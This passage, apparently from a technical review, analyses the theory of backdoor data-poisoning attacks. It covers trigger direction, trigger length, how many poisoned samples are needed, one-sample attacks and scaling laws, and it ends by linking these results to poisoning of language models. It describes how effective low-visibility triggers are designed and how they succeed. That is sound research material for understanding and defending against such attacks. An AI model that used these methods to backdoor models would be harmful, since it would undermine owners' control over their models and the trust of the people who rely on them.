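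The direction with the largest trigger weight will often have the highest attack success rate too, but the theorem does not guarantee this because it covers only the weight. By the same formulas, a low-variance trigger also leaves the model with a larger weight along the true class difference. That helps clean accuracy, but it gives the trigger a stronger class signal to overcome at test time.

### Twenty directions in a trained network

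Flynn and colleagues then tested the prediction on ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network that their proof does not cover. They trained it to tell aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10 and computed the eigenvectors of the covariance within each class, averaged over the two classes. They picked 20 of these, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, and used each as the trigger direction. The trigger had a length of 0.5 in both training and testing, and the poisoning rate was 5%. They repeated each test 25 times.

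The attack worked best along low-variance directions. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, so a trigger of length 0.5 spread over 3,072 values changes a typical value by about 0.009, or a little over two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

This experiment is better evidence about direction than the two-dimensional simulation, because it uses real photographs and a deep network and keeps the trigger length and poisoning rate fixed. But the directions differed in more than variance. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values, so low-variance directions are mostly fine-grained patterns and high-variance directions are mostly smooth ones. The network might learn fine patterns more easily for reasons unrelated to variance, such as how its filters process small details. The eigenvectors may also have differed in how closely they aligned with the difference between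 the average aeroplane image and the average car image.

### Separability as a design criterion

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, start from the same idea to design triggers for correctly labelled poison. They score a trigger by how well a single projection can separate clean images from the same images with the trigger added. For a projection w, they take the squared distance between the two groups' means and divide it by the sum of their variances. The score is the highest value that any w can achieve, and it equals

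½ η·(C⁻¹η),

where C is now the covariance of clean images as a whole.

The square root of η·(C⁻¹η) is the trigger's Mahalanobis length. It equals the standardised length when the trigger lies along an eigenvector of C. In other directions it is larger, because the best projection no longer points the same way as the trigger. In Wang and colleagues' simulation, the trigger of length 3 at 45° is 2.3 standard deviations long along its own direction and has a Mahalanobis length of 3.2.

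Yang and colleagues' trigger worked with very little poison. They altered 20 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, changed no pixel value by more than 10/255, and kept every label correct. ResNet-18 then gave the target label to 95.72% of triggered test images. Its accuracy on clean images was 94.55%, compared with 94.14% for a model trained without poison. On a set of face photographs, 20 poisoned images out of 162,770 gave a 100% attack success rate. On a harder set of 100 ImageNet classes, the attack needed 520 poisoned images out of about 129,000 and a limit of 16/255 to reach 83.76%. Models trained on clean data gave the target label to at most 5.2% of triggered images, so the poisoned networks had learned almost all of their response to the trigger from the poison.

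A comparison of patterns on CIFAR-10, with the same poison count and pixel limit, shows how much direction matters. A random pattern that changed every pixel value by the full 10/255 had a success rate of only 4.15%. The final trigger also changes every pixel value by 10/255, so the two have the same length before clipping to the valid brightness range.

The same comparison shows that the score alone does not reliably predict the success rate. Yang and colleagues estimated the covariance of CIFAR-10 and searched for the pattern with the highest score, but its success rate was only 10.23%. When they limited the search to patterns that change all three colour channels equally, which alters brightness but not colour, the success rate rose to 93.48%. Restricting the search cannot raise the highest possible score, so the improvement must come from something the score leaves out or from errors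 in estimating it.

Yang and colleagues offer two plausible explanations. The directions of lowest variance may be colour patterns that do not give a network a stable cue. Small eigenvalues are also hard to estimate from a limited number of images, and inverting the covariance matrix magnifies the errors. The unrestricted pattern may therefore have separated the images less well than its estimated score indicated.

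The success rate also depends on the network. With the same 20 poisoned images, it was 98.83% for DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, but only 35.77% for ViT-Small, a transformer. The trigger's Mahalanobis length was the same for both, because it depends only on the trigger and the clean data. Yang and colleagues therefore distinguish a trigger's separability from whether training picks it up, which they test by experiment.

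### Do existing attacks favour low-variance directions?

Wang and colleagues also looked for the low-variance pattern in four published attacks on CIFAR-10: the corner patch from *BadNets*; WaNet, which slightly warps the image; and Adaptive Patch and Adaptive Blend, which aim to make poisoned samples harder to distinguish from clean ones inside the trained network. For each coordinate of the data, they divided the change caused by the attack by the coordinate's standard deviation and plotted the result against the variance.

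WaNet and the two adaptive attacks produced larger relative changes in low-variance coordinates than in high-variance ones. This comparison relates only the size of a change to the variance and does not measure attack success, but Wang and colleagues take it as confirmation that these attacks are more effective than the corner patch, in line with their theory.

Dividing by the standard deviation can by itself make the plot show larger changes at low variance. If an attack changes every coordinate by 0.01, the relative change is 0.04 where the standard deviation is 0.25, and 0.2 where it is 0.05. A corner patch leaves most pixels untouched, so it would not produce the same pattern. The contrast between the patch and the other attacks may partly reflect how many coordinates each one alters.

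Single coordinates are also a rough substitute for eigenvectors, and the four attacks differ in shape, size and method as well as in direction. A correlation across them can show that successful attacks are compatible with the theory, but not that they succeed because of low variance. Testing for that cause requires changing the direction while keeping the length, poisoning rate and network the same, as Flynn and colleagues did with their 20 eigenvectors.

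## How small can a trigger be?

According to Wang and colleagues, the length a trigger needs depends on whether clean data vary in every direction. If they do and are Gaussian, the length must grow in proportion to √(ln n), even in the best direction, where n is the number of training samples. If the data leave a direction unused, a trigger along it succeeds at any length above zero.

The length in the first requirement grows slowly with n. Between n = 100 and n = 1,000,000, ln n triples, so the length rises by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. The second answer is more striking, but it depends on an assumption about the learner that is harder to meet as the trigger shrinks.

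### What counts as success

Wang and colleagues compare the poisoned model with a model trained on clean data. The attack succeeds if the poisoned model's risk on both clean and triggered inputs stays within a constant multiple of the clean model's risk as n grows.

This standard gets stricter with more data, because the clean model keeps improving. If a trigger is 8 standard deviations long, a boundary halfway along it puts about 3 in 100,000 clean inputs on the wrong side, which no owner would notice. But if n is large enough, the clean model's risk falls below that, and the attack no longer counts as successful. The √(ln n) rule therefore doesn't mean that a fixed trigger gets weaker as the dataset grows.

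The standard can also be very easy to meet. Wang and colleagues note that for learners such as nearest neighbours, squared error often falls like n^(−2/(d+2)) with n samples in d dimensions. Going from 100 samples to a million cuts this error by a factor of 100 in two dimensions, but by only about 2% in the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image. A poisoned model can then match the clean model's risk because both models perform poorly.

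### Why the length grows with √(ln n)

The upper bounds on risk contain the learning error E and the tail T, the chance that a clean input lies at least a quarter of a trigger length from its class mean. To show that a short trigger fails, Wang and colleagues also need lower bounds. With the absolute difference between probabilities as the loss, these are

clean risk ≥ k₁ρG − k₂E

triggered risk ≥ k₁(1 − ρ)G − k₂E.

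G measures how many clean inputs lie where triggered inputs are most common. It is the lowest density of clean non-target inputs within a small fixed distance of the point one trigger length from their mean. The constants k₁ and k₂ depend only on that fixed distance and the clean data, and the trigger must be more than twice that distance long. If G is large compared with E, the model must make errors on both clean and triggered inputs.

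For Gaussian data, G decreases with the standardised length L like e^(−L²/2) and T like e^(−L²/32), up to factors that change more slowly. Suppose the clean model's risk, and with it E, falls like n^(−κ) for some positive κ.

- If L² is at most c·ln n, with c below 2κ, then G falls more slowly than n^(−κ). The lower bounds eventually exceed any multiple of the clean model's risk, and the attack fails.
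- If L² is at least 32κ·ln n, then T falls at least as fast as n^(−κ). The upper bounds stay within a constant multiple of the clean model's risk, and the attack succeeds.

The threshold for L therefore lies between √(2κ·ln n) and √(32κ·ln n), which differ by a factor of four. With κ = ½, these formulas give about 2.1 and 8.6 standard deviations at 100 samples, and 3.7 and 14.9 at a million. They leave out constants, so they are a better guide to how the threshold grows with n than to its size.

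A direct estimate of the overlap narrows the range. The densities of the clean and triggered inputs cross about L/2 standard deviations from each mean, so the overlap shrinks roughly as e^(−L²/8). The threshold is therefore near √(8κ·ln n), which is about 4.3 standard deviations for 100 samples and 7.4 for a million.

The requirement is almost meaningless when learning is slow. With 60,000 samples and κ = 2/786 (the rate for 784 dimensions), a trigger of just under one standard deviation satisfies the formula. A boundary halfway between the two groups would then put almost a third of each group on the wrong side.

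The logarithm appears because the standard for a successful attack changes with n. If the attacker only wants a particular success rate, the required trigger length need not grow with n. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* analyzes a linear classifier with unlimited data and no penalty on its weights. It finds that, at a given poisoning rate, the shortest sufficient trigger is a fixed number of standard deviations long if the trigger is at right angles to the class difference after rescaling for the spread of the data.

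In both results, the required length is proportional to the standard deviation σ along the trigger, so the required length approaches zero as σ does.

### Why any length works in an unused direction

When σ is zero, every clean input matches its class mean along v, so T is zero for every positive trigger length. The two class means also coincide along v, which satisfies the theorem's condition on the trigger's length. The upper bounds then depend only on E and the poisoning rate, not on the trigger's length. G is also zero, so the lower bounds no longer rule anything out. Wang and colleagues assume that E, the poisoned model's error on its own training distribution, shrinks at the same rate as the clean model's error. At a fixed poisoning rate, both risks then stay within a constant multiple of the clean model's risk, and the attack succeeds.

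Wang and colleagues say this theorem explains attacks with imperceptible triggers, citing one that Li and colleagues published in 2021. That attack computes a different faint pattern for each image, but the theorem covers a single fixed vector, so the explanation is at best indirect.

They also prove a version for generative models, which produce images or text instead of labels. They tested it with triggers that were new but not small. An image diffusion model learned to draw a 7 with a square in the corner when it received a class label that did not occur in the clean data. A translation model learned to output a chosen word when the input contained the name "Brunson", with a success rate above 96%. These experiments show that a model can learn a separate response to an unfamiliar input, but not whether it can do so when the unfamiliar part is arbitrarily small.

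### Shorter triggers need more data

The theorem applies to a trigger of fixed length as n grows. It guarantees that a trigger of length 0.001 will succeed given enough data, and so will one of length 0.000001, though the second may need far more. It does not imply that an attacker facing a particular dataset can make the trigger as short as they like.

The assumption about E hides this effect. A non-target input x should receive a non-target probability near 1, while x + η should receive 0. The function the model must learn therefore changes by about 1 over a distance of ‖η‖, so its slope is of order 1/‖η‖. Wang and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that the clean and poisoned tasks often belong to the same class of functions, for which the same learning rates hold. This is reasonable for any fixed trigger, because the slope is fixed, but the constant in front of the rate grows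 with the slope.

One example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training sample. Clean non-target inputs lie along a horizontal segment of length 1. Of the 1,000 training samples, 100 are poisoned, and the clean and poisoned samples are each evenly spaced. The trigger shifts an input upwards.

Poisoned samples are 0.01 apart, so a triggered test input is never more than about 0.005 from one. Every clean sample is at least a trigger length away, so a trigger longer than 0.005 always works. If the trigger is 0.001 long, most triggered inputs are closer to a clean sample, and only about a fifth of them receive the target label. With 10,000 samples and the same poisoning rate, the poisoned samples are 0.001 apart, and a trigger of length 0.001 works on every input.

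In this example, halving the trigger's size requires twice as much data. If the clean data filled an s-dimensional cube, halving the trigger's size would require about 2ˢ times as much data, because samples spread out more thinly in more dimensions. For s = 10, that is about 1,000 times as much.

A linear classifier does not need a poisoned sample near each input, because it applies the same linear boundary to all inputs. But it needs a large weight along the trigger direction.

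### Shorter triggers need larger weights

A support vector machine, trained to minimize ½‖w‖² plus C times the total hinge loss, illustrates the effect of limiting the weights. In a simple example, the clean points are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), labelled +1 and −1. The training set also contains m poisoned copies of (−1, ε), all labelled +1, so the trigger is an upward shift of ε along the second axis, which the clean points don't use. For now, the first weight is fixed at 1, which gives the clean points zero hinge loss.

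If b is the second weight, each poisoned copy has the score −1 + bε and the hinge loss max(0, 2 − bε). Apart from constants, training minimises

½b² + Cm·max(0, 2 − bε).

While the loss is positive, raising b slightly lowers the second term at the rate Cmε and raises the first at the rate b. The two balance at b = Cmε. A triggered input then has the score

−1 + Cmε²,

which reaches zero when ε = 1/√(Cm). Shorter triggers do not change the label. Once Cmε² exceeds 2, the loss is already zero at b = 2/ε, and the weight stops there.

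For Cm = 100, the shortest trigger that works is 0.1:

| Trigger length ε | Second weight b | Score of a triggered input | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | −0.99 | unchanged |
| 0.05 | 5 | −0.75 | unchanged |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0 | target, if zero counts as positive |
| 0.12 | 12 | 0.44 | target |
| 0.2 | 10 | 1 | target |

The short triggers fail only because the penalty discourages the large weight they would need. Triggered points don't overlap with clean ones, since every clean point has a second coordinate of zero. Halving the trigger halves both the weight the model learns and how far a given weight moves the score, so the trigger's effect falls to a quarter.

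Flynn and colleagues derive a formula for squared loss that behaves the same way. When the training strength r is small, the learned weight is nearly proportional to r. If the attacker uses the same short trigger at test time, its effect on the score is proportional to r².

### If the first weight can move

The poisoned copies also push the first weight down, because a smaller first weight makes their score less negative. Clean samples push it back up if it falls below 1. Let N be the number of clean samples, counting copies at both points. If N is at least m + 1/C, the first weight stays at exactly 1 and the threshold remains 1/√(Cm).

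With fewer clean samples, the first weight falls to some value a below 1, so a shorter trigger can outweigh it and the threshold drops to √(a/(Cm)). Take C = 0.1 and m = 1,000, so that Cm is again 100. With at least 1,010 clean samples, the shortest working trigger is 0.1. With 1,004, the first weight falls to 0.4 and the shortest working trigger is about 0.063. If poisoned copies outnumber clean samples, a short trigger can make the first weight negative, and the model then misclassifies the clean points.

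An attacker who poisons a small share of the data is in the first situation, so holding the weight at 1 does not distort the example. But real clean data lie at many distances from the boundary, so the weights would shift more gradually.

### Whether more data removes the limit

The example is consistent with the any-length theorem under one way of setting the penalty but contradicts it under another. Suppose the owner keeps C = 1 as the dataset grows, and the poisoning rate is 5%. With 2,000 samples, there are 100 poisoned copies, and the shortest working trigger has length 0.1. With 200,000 samples, the shortest length falls to 0.01. A trigger of any fixed length therefore works once the dataset is large enough, as the theorem claims.

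Many owners instead minimise the average loss plus a fixed penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖², as Flynn and colleagues do. This is equivalent to setting C = 1/(λn), so C falls as the dataset grows. The shortest working trigger then has length √(λ/ρ), which does not depend on n. With λ = 0.0005 and a poisoning rate ρ of 5%, that length is 0.1 for both 2,000 and 200,000 samples. If the trigger is shorter, this learner never achieves the ordinary learning rate on the poisoned task, so it violates the assumption Wang and colleagues make.

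Stopping training early has a similar effect. Suppose the owner removes the penalty, starts the second weight at zero and uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the total loss. Until the model fits the poisoned copies, each step of size h adds hmε to the second weight. After K such steps, the trigger raises the score by Khmε². A trigger one tenth as long needs 100 times as many steps to raise the score by the same amount.

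Experimental results are consistent with this. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) reports that models learned backdoors faster with weaker regularisation (a smaller penalty on complexity) and more passes through the training data. It concludes that a suitable penalty may make a model less vulnerable.

Rescaling the data can undo this protection. Owners of tabular data often divide each column by its standard deviation. Suppose a column is 0 in every clean sample and ε in every poisoned one. At a poisoning rate of ρ, its standard deviation is ε√(ρ(1 − ρ)), so after division the trigger has length 1/√(ρ(1 − ρ)), whatever ε was. At a poisoning rate of 5%, that is about 4.6. A trigger of length one millionth therefore becomes as easy to learn as a trigger of length one. This assumes the trigger occupies a single column and the owner computes the standard deviation from the poisoned dataset.

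### The margin theorem

Manoj and Blum assume that some linear rule classifies all clean data with a margin of γ, and they prove a limit for a learner whose weight vector has length at most 1/γ. This length is just enough to give every clean input a score of at least 1 with the correct sign. A training sample has margin loss if its score falls short of this.

According to the theorem, no permitted weight vector brings the margin loss to zero if the trigger has length at most γ and there are enough clean and poisoned samples. The required number of each kind of sample grows with (R/γ)², where R is the length of the longest clean input.

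The proof supposes that some permitted w does reach zero loss. With enough samples, w must then also do well on most new inputs, both clean and triggered. So there is some non-target input x with a score of −1 or lower, while x + η has a score of at least 1. The trigger alone has to raise the score by at least 2, so

2 ≤ w·η ≤ ‖w‖·‖η‖ ≤ ‖η‖/γ.

The trigger must therefore be at least 2γ long, which contradicts the assumption. The argument rules out every trigger shorter than 2γ, twice the range the theorem states.

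Even a trigger of length 2γ is not always enough. In the example with clean points at −1 and 1, the margin is 1 and the weight vector has length at most 1. Only (1, 0) gives both clean points the required score, and it puts no weight on the second coordinate, so a perpendicular trigger of any length leaves some margin loss. If the limit were 2, the learner could use (1, √3), and a trigger of length about 1.15 would be enough.

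Shorter triggers can still work, because a model can give a poisoned sample the attacker's label and still have margin loss on it. In the table above, the trigger of length 0.12 changes the label even though each poisoned copy scores only 0.44, short of the required 1. The learner might also accept errors on some clean samples in order to fit the poison. The theorem does give a warning sign to an owner who knows the clean margin in advance. If they cannot reach zero margin loss, something in the training set does not fit. Manoj and Blum present this as an example of how prior knowledge could help a learner detect a backdoor.

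### How success falls as triggers get fainter

Wang and colleagues tested length on trained networks with a square patch in the bottom right corner of each image. The patch was 2 by 2 pixels on MNIST and 3 by 3 on CIFAR-10, and it replaced the original pixels with a single brightness value. They varied this value from 1 to 30 on the usual scale of 0 to 255 and kept the poisoning rate at 5%. The results for ResNet were:

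| Pixel value | MNIST clean accuracy | MNIST attack success | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 72% | 82% | 51% |
| 3 | 89% | 91% | 81% | 62% |
| 10 | 98% | 97% | 87% | 80% |
| 15 | 99% | 97% | 90% | 87% |
| 30 | 99% | 99% | 93% | 99% |

On MNIST, the pixel value is a good measure of trigger length because the corner is normally black. A patch with value p adds p to four pixels, so its length is 2p, or 2p/255 if brightness runs from 0 to 1. On that scale, the faintest patch has a length of about 0.008 and the brightest about 0.24.

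On MNIST, the network still gave the target label to 72% of triggered images when the patch had a value of 1, the smallest change that an ordinary image file can store. Faint patches did worse than bright ones, although the any-length theorem predicts that every patch in the table will succeed if the corner is black in all clean images and there is enough data. This difference is consistent with a network that has limited data, weights or training time.

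The fall in clean accuracy is harder to explain. With only 5% poison, a network that ignored the patch and learned the digits should have kept its accuracy near 99%. An accuracy of 82% suggests that the faint poison disrupted training in a way the theory does not describe. The table has no error bars, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

The CIFAR-10 results are weak evidence about the effect of trigger length, because the patch replaces the original corner pixels, which are usually not black in photographs. If a corner pixel has a brightness of 120, a patch value of 1 changes it by 119, while a value of 30 changes it by 90. For such a photograph, the trigger gets about a quarter shorter as the patch value rises, yet the attack success rate nearly doubles across the table. One possible reason is that dark photographs naturally have nearly black corners, so a patch of value 1 overlaps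 more with clean data. Wang and colleagues interpret both datasets as showing that larger triggers work better, but only the MNIST experiment tests this.

In these tests, the trigger became fainter in training and at test time together. Flynn and colleagues varied only the training strength, using a 2 by 2 corner trigger in an aeroplane-and-car task and a fixed test strength of 0.5. Up to a certain training strength, a weaker training trigger meant a lower attack success rate, even though the attacked images did not change. A model trained on a faint trigger therefore learns a weaker rule, which probably explains part of the fall on MNIST.

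## How many poisoned samples are needed, and how strong must their trigger be?

One poisoned sample can be enough, but it may have to be far longer than any clean input. An attacker who adds more samples can use a weaker trigger in each, and how much weaker depends on the kind of model. If the test trigger has a fixed length, the attack works best when the training trigger has moderate strength.

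### A fixed number or a fixed share

Manoj and Blum give a number of poisoned samples that is large enough however many clean samples there are. It depends on the VC dimension D of the model class, on the share ε of triggered inputs that may escape the target label, and on the probability δ that the attack misses this standard. The number is of order

(D + log(1/δ))/ε.

A linear classifier on the 784 pixel values of an MNIST image has D = 784. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 15,800 poisoned samples, up to a constant factor that the theorem doesn't specify. That would be 21% of the training set if there were 60,000 clean images, and 0.26% if there were 6 million.

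Adding clean samples does not raise the number of poisoned samples needed, because the learner still fits every poisoned sample without error. The formula holds even for the worst rule the learner might pick, so real attacks can need far fewer poisoned samples, and Chen and colleagues needed only about 50.

When a penalty of fixed strength λ is added to the average loss, the trigger length needed can depend on the share ρ of training samples that are poisoned, rather than on their number. The shortest working trigger can then have length √(λ/ρ). With 15,800 poisoned samples, such a trigger would have to be about nine times as long among 6 million clean images as among 60,000.

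### One sample against all the others

Neither the formula above nor the risk bounds of Wang and colleagues help with a single poisoned sample. Their bound on triggered risk divides the learning error by ρ, so with one poisoned sample in 1,000 it multiplies the error by 1,000. Peinemann and colleagues instead examine the optimum of the training objective directly.

The learner is again the support vector machine, with C as the weight on the hinge losses. The attacker picks a random unit direction v and adds the sample rv with the label +1. The proof shows that if r is large enough, the trained model gives this sample a score of at least 1.

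Suppose the score were below 1. A small step of the weights in the direction rv would then affect the objective in three ways:

- The penalty would rise at a rate below 1, because this rate equals the sample's score.
- The loss on the poisoned sample would fall at the rate Cr².
- The loss on the clean samples might rise, but at a rate of at most CnkRr. Here n is the number of clean samples, R is the length of the longest one, and k is the largest cosine, ignoring its sign, of the angle between v and any clean sample.

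If Cr² is greater than 1 + CnkRr, the step lowers the objective, so the weights were not optimal. Solving for r gives the training strength that rules this out:

r > ½(nkR + √(n²k²R² + 4/C)).

Some length always satisfies this condition, because the poisoned sample's effect grows with r² and the clean samples' effect only with r.

At test time, the attacker adds B copies of the poisoned sample to an ordinary input, where B is a bound on the size of the model's scores on clean inputs. Each copy raises the score by at least 1, so B copies bring any clean input's score to zero or above, which counts as the target label.

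The attacker has to know n, C, the learning algorithm and the type of model, and needs bounds on R and B, but does not need to see any training sample. Peinemann and colleagues contrast this with a one-sample attack that Hoang published in 2024. Hoang's attacker has to know the whole training set to compute a sample whose gradient exactly balances the gradients of all the other samples.

### How long one sample must be

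With n = 1,000, R = 1, C = 1 and k = 0.1, the formula gives a required training strength of about 100. If the attacker knows an unused direction, k is zero and any strength above 1 is enough. The test trigger is B times as long as the sample, so with B = 2 its length is about 200 in the first case and just over 2 in the second, both longer than any clean input.

A random direction is this close to perpendicular only if the data have many dimensions. For all 1,000 cosines to be below 0.1 with 99% probability, the data must have nearly 2,000 dimensions. With the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image, k would be about 0.16, and the required length would rise to about 160.

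The formula describes the worst case, in which every clean sample has a positive hinge loss and opposes the poisoned sample as strongly as the cosine bound allows. In practice, a trained classifier often has no hinge loss on most clean samples, and the effects of the rest partly cancel. If only 50 of the 1,000 samples had a positive loss, the same calculation would give a length of about 5.2.

Linear regression requires a longer poisoned sample because the attacker wants an exact output. Under squared error, the sample's effect on the weights fades as the model's prediction for it approaches its label. If the label is 1 and the attacker wants the prediction to reach at least 0.9, the required length with the same n, R, C and k is about 2,000, or 3 in a direction that the clean data do not use. The attacker also has to query the poisoned model to work out how much of the trigger to add to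 each test input.

If the trigger lies in a direction that clean data do not use, poisoning does not change a linear model's outputs on clean data. For other directions, Peinemann and colleagues adapt the clean-risk bound of Wang and colleagues. With one poisoned sample in 1,000, the clean risk is at most 1.001 times the model's risk on the poisoned training distribution. This guarantees a small clean risk only if the risk on the poisoned distribution is small, which the bound does not establish. The bound also assumes that each training sample is poisoned at random with probability 1/1,000, so about 37% of the training sets it averages over contain no poison.

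Anyone who sorted the training set by length would notice a sample of length 100 among data of length at most 1, though Peinemann and colleagues do not study detection.

### Extending the proof to neural networks

Peinemann and colleagues also prove a version for ReLU networks, in which each hidden layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and replaces negative results with zero. The networks have no bias terms (constants added in each layer) and start from random Gaussian weights. They train on squared error with gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

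The proof tracks the lengths and angles of the inputs from layer to layer. These change predictably only if the layers are very wide and training changes each layer's weights by a limited amount. Under these conditions, as the poisoned sample gets longer, its effect on its own output still grows faster than the clean samples' effect on that output. If the poisoned sample is long enough, its output therefore comes close to its label of 1 at some point in training. The theorem does not guarantee that the output stays there until training ends.

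Hidden layers also bring the poisoned sample closer to the clean data. In very wide layers with random weights, two perpendicular inputs have a cosine of about 0.32 after one layer and 0.49 after two. A trigger in an unused direction of the input space therefore overlaps with clean data inside the network. This is one reason why the result that clean outputs stay identical holds for linear models but not for networks with hidden layers.

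The test-time argument relies on the missing bias terms. Without them, doubling an input doubles the output, so for a poisoned sample p, a clean input x and a positive number a,

f(x + ap) = a·f(p + x/a).

When a is large, adding x/a changes p only slightly. Suppose f(p) is at least 0.9, clean inputs have length at most 1, and the output changes by at most 2 per unit of distance near p. Then f(x + ap) is at least 0.9a − 2, which is positive once a exceeds about 2.2. The attacker has to know this rate of change and the size of the region where it holds. Unlike a faint trigger hidden in a normal image, this trigger is so large that the clean input hardly affects the output.

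### One sample on seven datasets

Peinemann and colleagues tested random directions on seven datasets. Five were for classification: spam emails, phishing websites, forest cover types, odd and even MNIST digits, and vehicles and animals in CIFAR-10. The two regression tasks were to predict the severity of Parkinson's symptoms from voice recordings and the age of abalone from their measurements. The training sets ranged from 1,000 to about 50,000 samples. The researchers used linear models and ReLU networks with three or five hidden layers, and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data.

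In the classification tasks, a single poisoned sample gave a 100% attack success rate if it was long enough. Performance on clean data fell modestly in some cases. In the regression tasks, attackers who could not query the model made larger errors, but these errors shrank as the poisoned sample grew longer.

The poisoned samples were much shorter than the theory requires. For the spam, CIFAR-10 and Parkinson's data, the poisoned sample was no longer than the longest clean input. The spam dataset has 57 features and about 2,000 training samples, so the formula for a linear classifier would require a poisoned sample more than 1,000 times as long as the longest clean input.

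Triggers used at test time were often longer, as vectors, than the poisoned sample. The spam trigger was no longer than the longest clean input, but the CIFAR-10 trigger was about four times that length, which is too large a change to fit into an ordinary image. The largest change an image file allows is turning every pixel from black to white, and the brightest CIFAR-10 photographs are already much more than a quarter as long as that change. The CIFAR-10 result therefore applies to an attacker who can feed arbitrary numbers into the model, but not to one who has to submit a normal picture.

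### The exchange rate between poison and strength

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* calculates how trigger strength must change as the poisoning rate falls. Clean data come from two Gaussian classes with the same covariance. The attacker adds the trigger to some samples of one class and relabels them as the other class. The trigger is equally strong in training and at test time. Training minimises squared error with unlimited data and no penalty on the weights.

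The model is a single quadratic neuron,

f(x) = w·x + ½β(u·x)² + c.

The first and last terms form an ordinary linear classifier. The middle term is the square of the input's component along a direction u, multiplied by a learned coefficient β. The paper compares a linear model, where β is zero, with a "feature-learning" model, where u is the direction best suited to detecting the trigger.

Let L be the trigger's Mahalanobis length in standard deviations, and suppose the trigger is at right angles to the class difference in those units. In the linear model, the poison gives the trigger direction a weight proportional to ρL, so a test trigger of length L moves the score in proportion to ρL². In the feature-learning model, β is proportional to ρL² and the squared trigger length contributes another factor of L², so the score moves in proportion to ρL⁴. These relationships hold while the effect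 is small.

For the attack to stay equally successful, the attacker has to keep ρL² constant in the linear model and ρL⁴ constant in the feature-learning model. The required trigger strength L scales as ρ^(−1/2) in the first and ρ^(−1/4) in the second. If the attacker uses a hundredth of the poison, the trigger must be 10 times as strong for the linear model and about 3.2 times as strong for the feature-learning model.

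For very low poisoning rates, the attack success rates approach

linear: Φ(−S + (2S + 1/S)·ρL²/(1 + ρL²))

feature learning: Φ(−S + (2S + 1/S)·ρL⁴/(2 + ρL⁴)).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and S is the distance from each class mean to the midpoint between them, in standard deviations. (The paper counts poison as a share of the attacked class, which is twice ρ, so its own formulas look slightly different.) With S = 1.5, clean accuracy is about 93%, and a 90% attack success rate requires roughly these lengths:

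| Poisoned samples | Linear model | Feature-learning model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 177 standard deviations | 16 standard deviations |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,770 standard deviations | 50 standard deviations |

Neither model reaches a 100% success rate. As the trigger gets stronger, the fractions in both formulas approach 1, so with S = 1.5 the rate levels off at about 98.5%. The clean data still determine how the model uses the class difference, and a few triggered inputs start too far inside their own class to cross the boundary.

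The linear model's exponent matches the √(λ/ρ) rule for a penalised learner. In the linear model, the spread of the clean data limits the weight along the trigger, as the penalty does for the penalised learner. According to the paper's commentary, a high-variance direction makes the attack easier, but the paper's formula for L implies the reverse.

### How far the faster law applies

The quarter-power law depends on the model learning the trigger's direction. In the main theorem, u already points in that direction before β is trained. A random u in many dimensions would be almost perpendicular to the trigger, and the neuron would behave almost like the linear model.

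To check the assumption, the researchers also trained u together with the other parameters, with a tenth of one class poisoned. The overlap between u and the best direction was 64% to 95% of its maximum, depending on the trigger's strength. A partial overlap can be enough, because with one sample in 10,000 of the attacked class poisoned, the quadratic term becomes the easier route for the attacker once the overlap exceeds about a tenth of its maximum.

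The paper reports a comparison on synthetic data and on three image datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. For the main test, the researchers measured the mean and covariance of two image classes and trained on 10,000 samples drawn from Gaussian distributions with those values, not on the images themselves. They then searched for the trigger strength that gave a success rate of 60% or 90%. Poisoned samples made up between 1% and 36% of the attacked class. The fitted exponents were close to −1/2 for the linear model and −1/4 for the quadratic neuron.

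This confirms the calculation for finite samples, but the data were designed to satisfy the theory's Gaussian assumption. The paper also trains a neural network in two ways, one that keeps its internal features nearly fixed and one that lets them change. When the features could change, a weaker trigger was enough at every poisoning rate on all four datasets. This supports the direction of the effect in a more realistic model, though not necessarily the exact exponents.

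Some of the reported gaps are larger than the theory can explain. In the MNIST comparison, with 1% of the attacked class poisoned and a trigger strength of 1, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with feature learning and 15% without. Clean accuracy was 97% with feature learning and 85% without. The theory predicts nearly equal clean accuracy for the two models, so the learned trigger detector cannot be the only difference between them.

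### The number of poisoned documents in language models

The question behind this analysis came from research on language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied how many poisoned samples an attacker needs as models and their training data grow. According to the summary in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, models of very different sizes required a nearly constant number of malicious documents, so the poisoning rate could fall as the training set grew.

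The quarter-power law explains only part of this result. If the number of poisoned documents stays the same while the clean data grow a hundredfold, ρ falls about a hundredfold, and the trigger would have to be 3.2 times as strong. Under both scaling laws, a trigger of fixed strength needs a fixed share of poison, so the number of poisoned documents would have to grow with the training set.

The theorem of Manoj and Blum fits better in this respect, because the number of poisoned samples it gives does not depend on the amount of clean data. Its main condition is also plausible for text, where a trigger phrase may never occur in clean documents. But the number rises with the flexibility of the model class, so the theorem does not explain why larger language models needed no more poisoned samples than smaller ones.

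### When a stronger training trigger weakens the attack

Both scaling laws assume that the trigger is equally strong in training and at test time. If the test strength is fixed, making the training trigger stronger helps only up to a point.

In a support vector machine trained with one poisoned sample of length r in an unused direction v, the weight along v is Cr if r is less than 1/√C and 1/r if it is greater. With C = 1, samples of length 0.5, 1, 2 and 100 give weights of 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0.01. A smaller weight is enough to give a longer sample a score of 1, so a short test trigger has little effect if the poisoned sample was very long. The attacker in the one-sample theorem avoids this problem by making the test trigger long as well.

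Flynn and colleagues prove that shifted poison has a similar peak. For squared loss and a penalty of strength λ, their formula for the average weight along the trigger takes an explicit form if the target class's mean μ and the trigger lie along two different eigenvectors of the covariance matrix:

b = τρQr / (AV + τρPr²),

with

- V = λ + τs², where s² is the variance along the trigger
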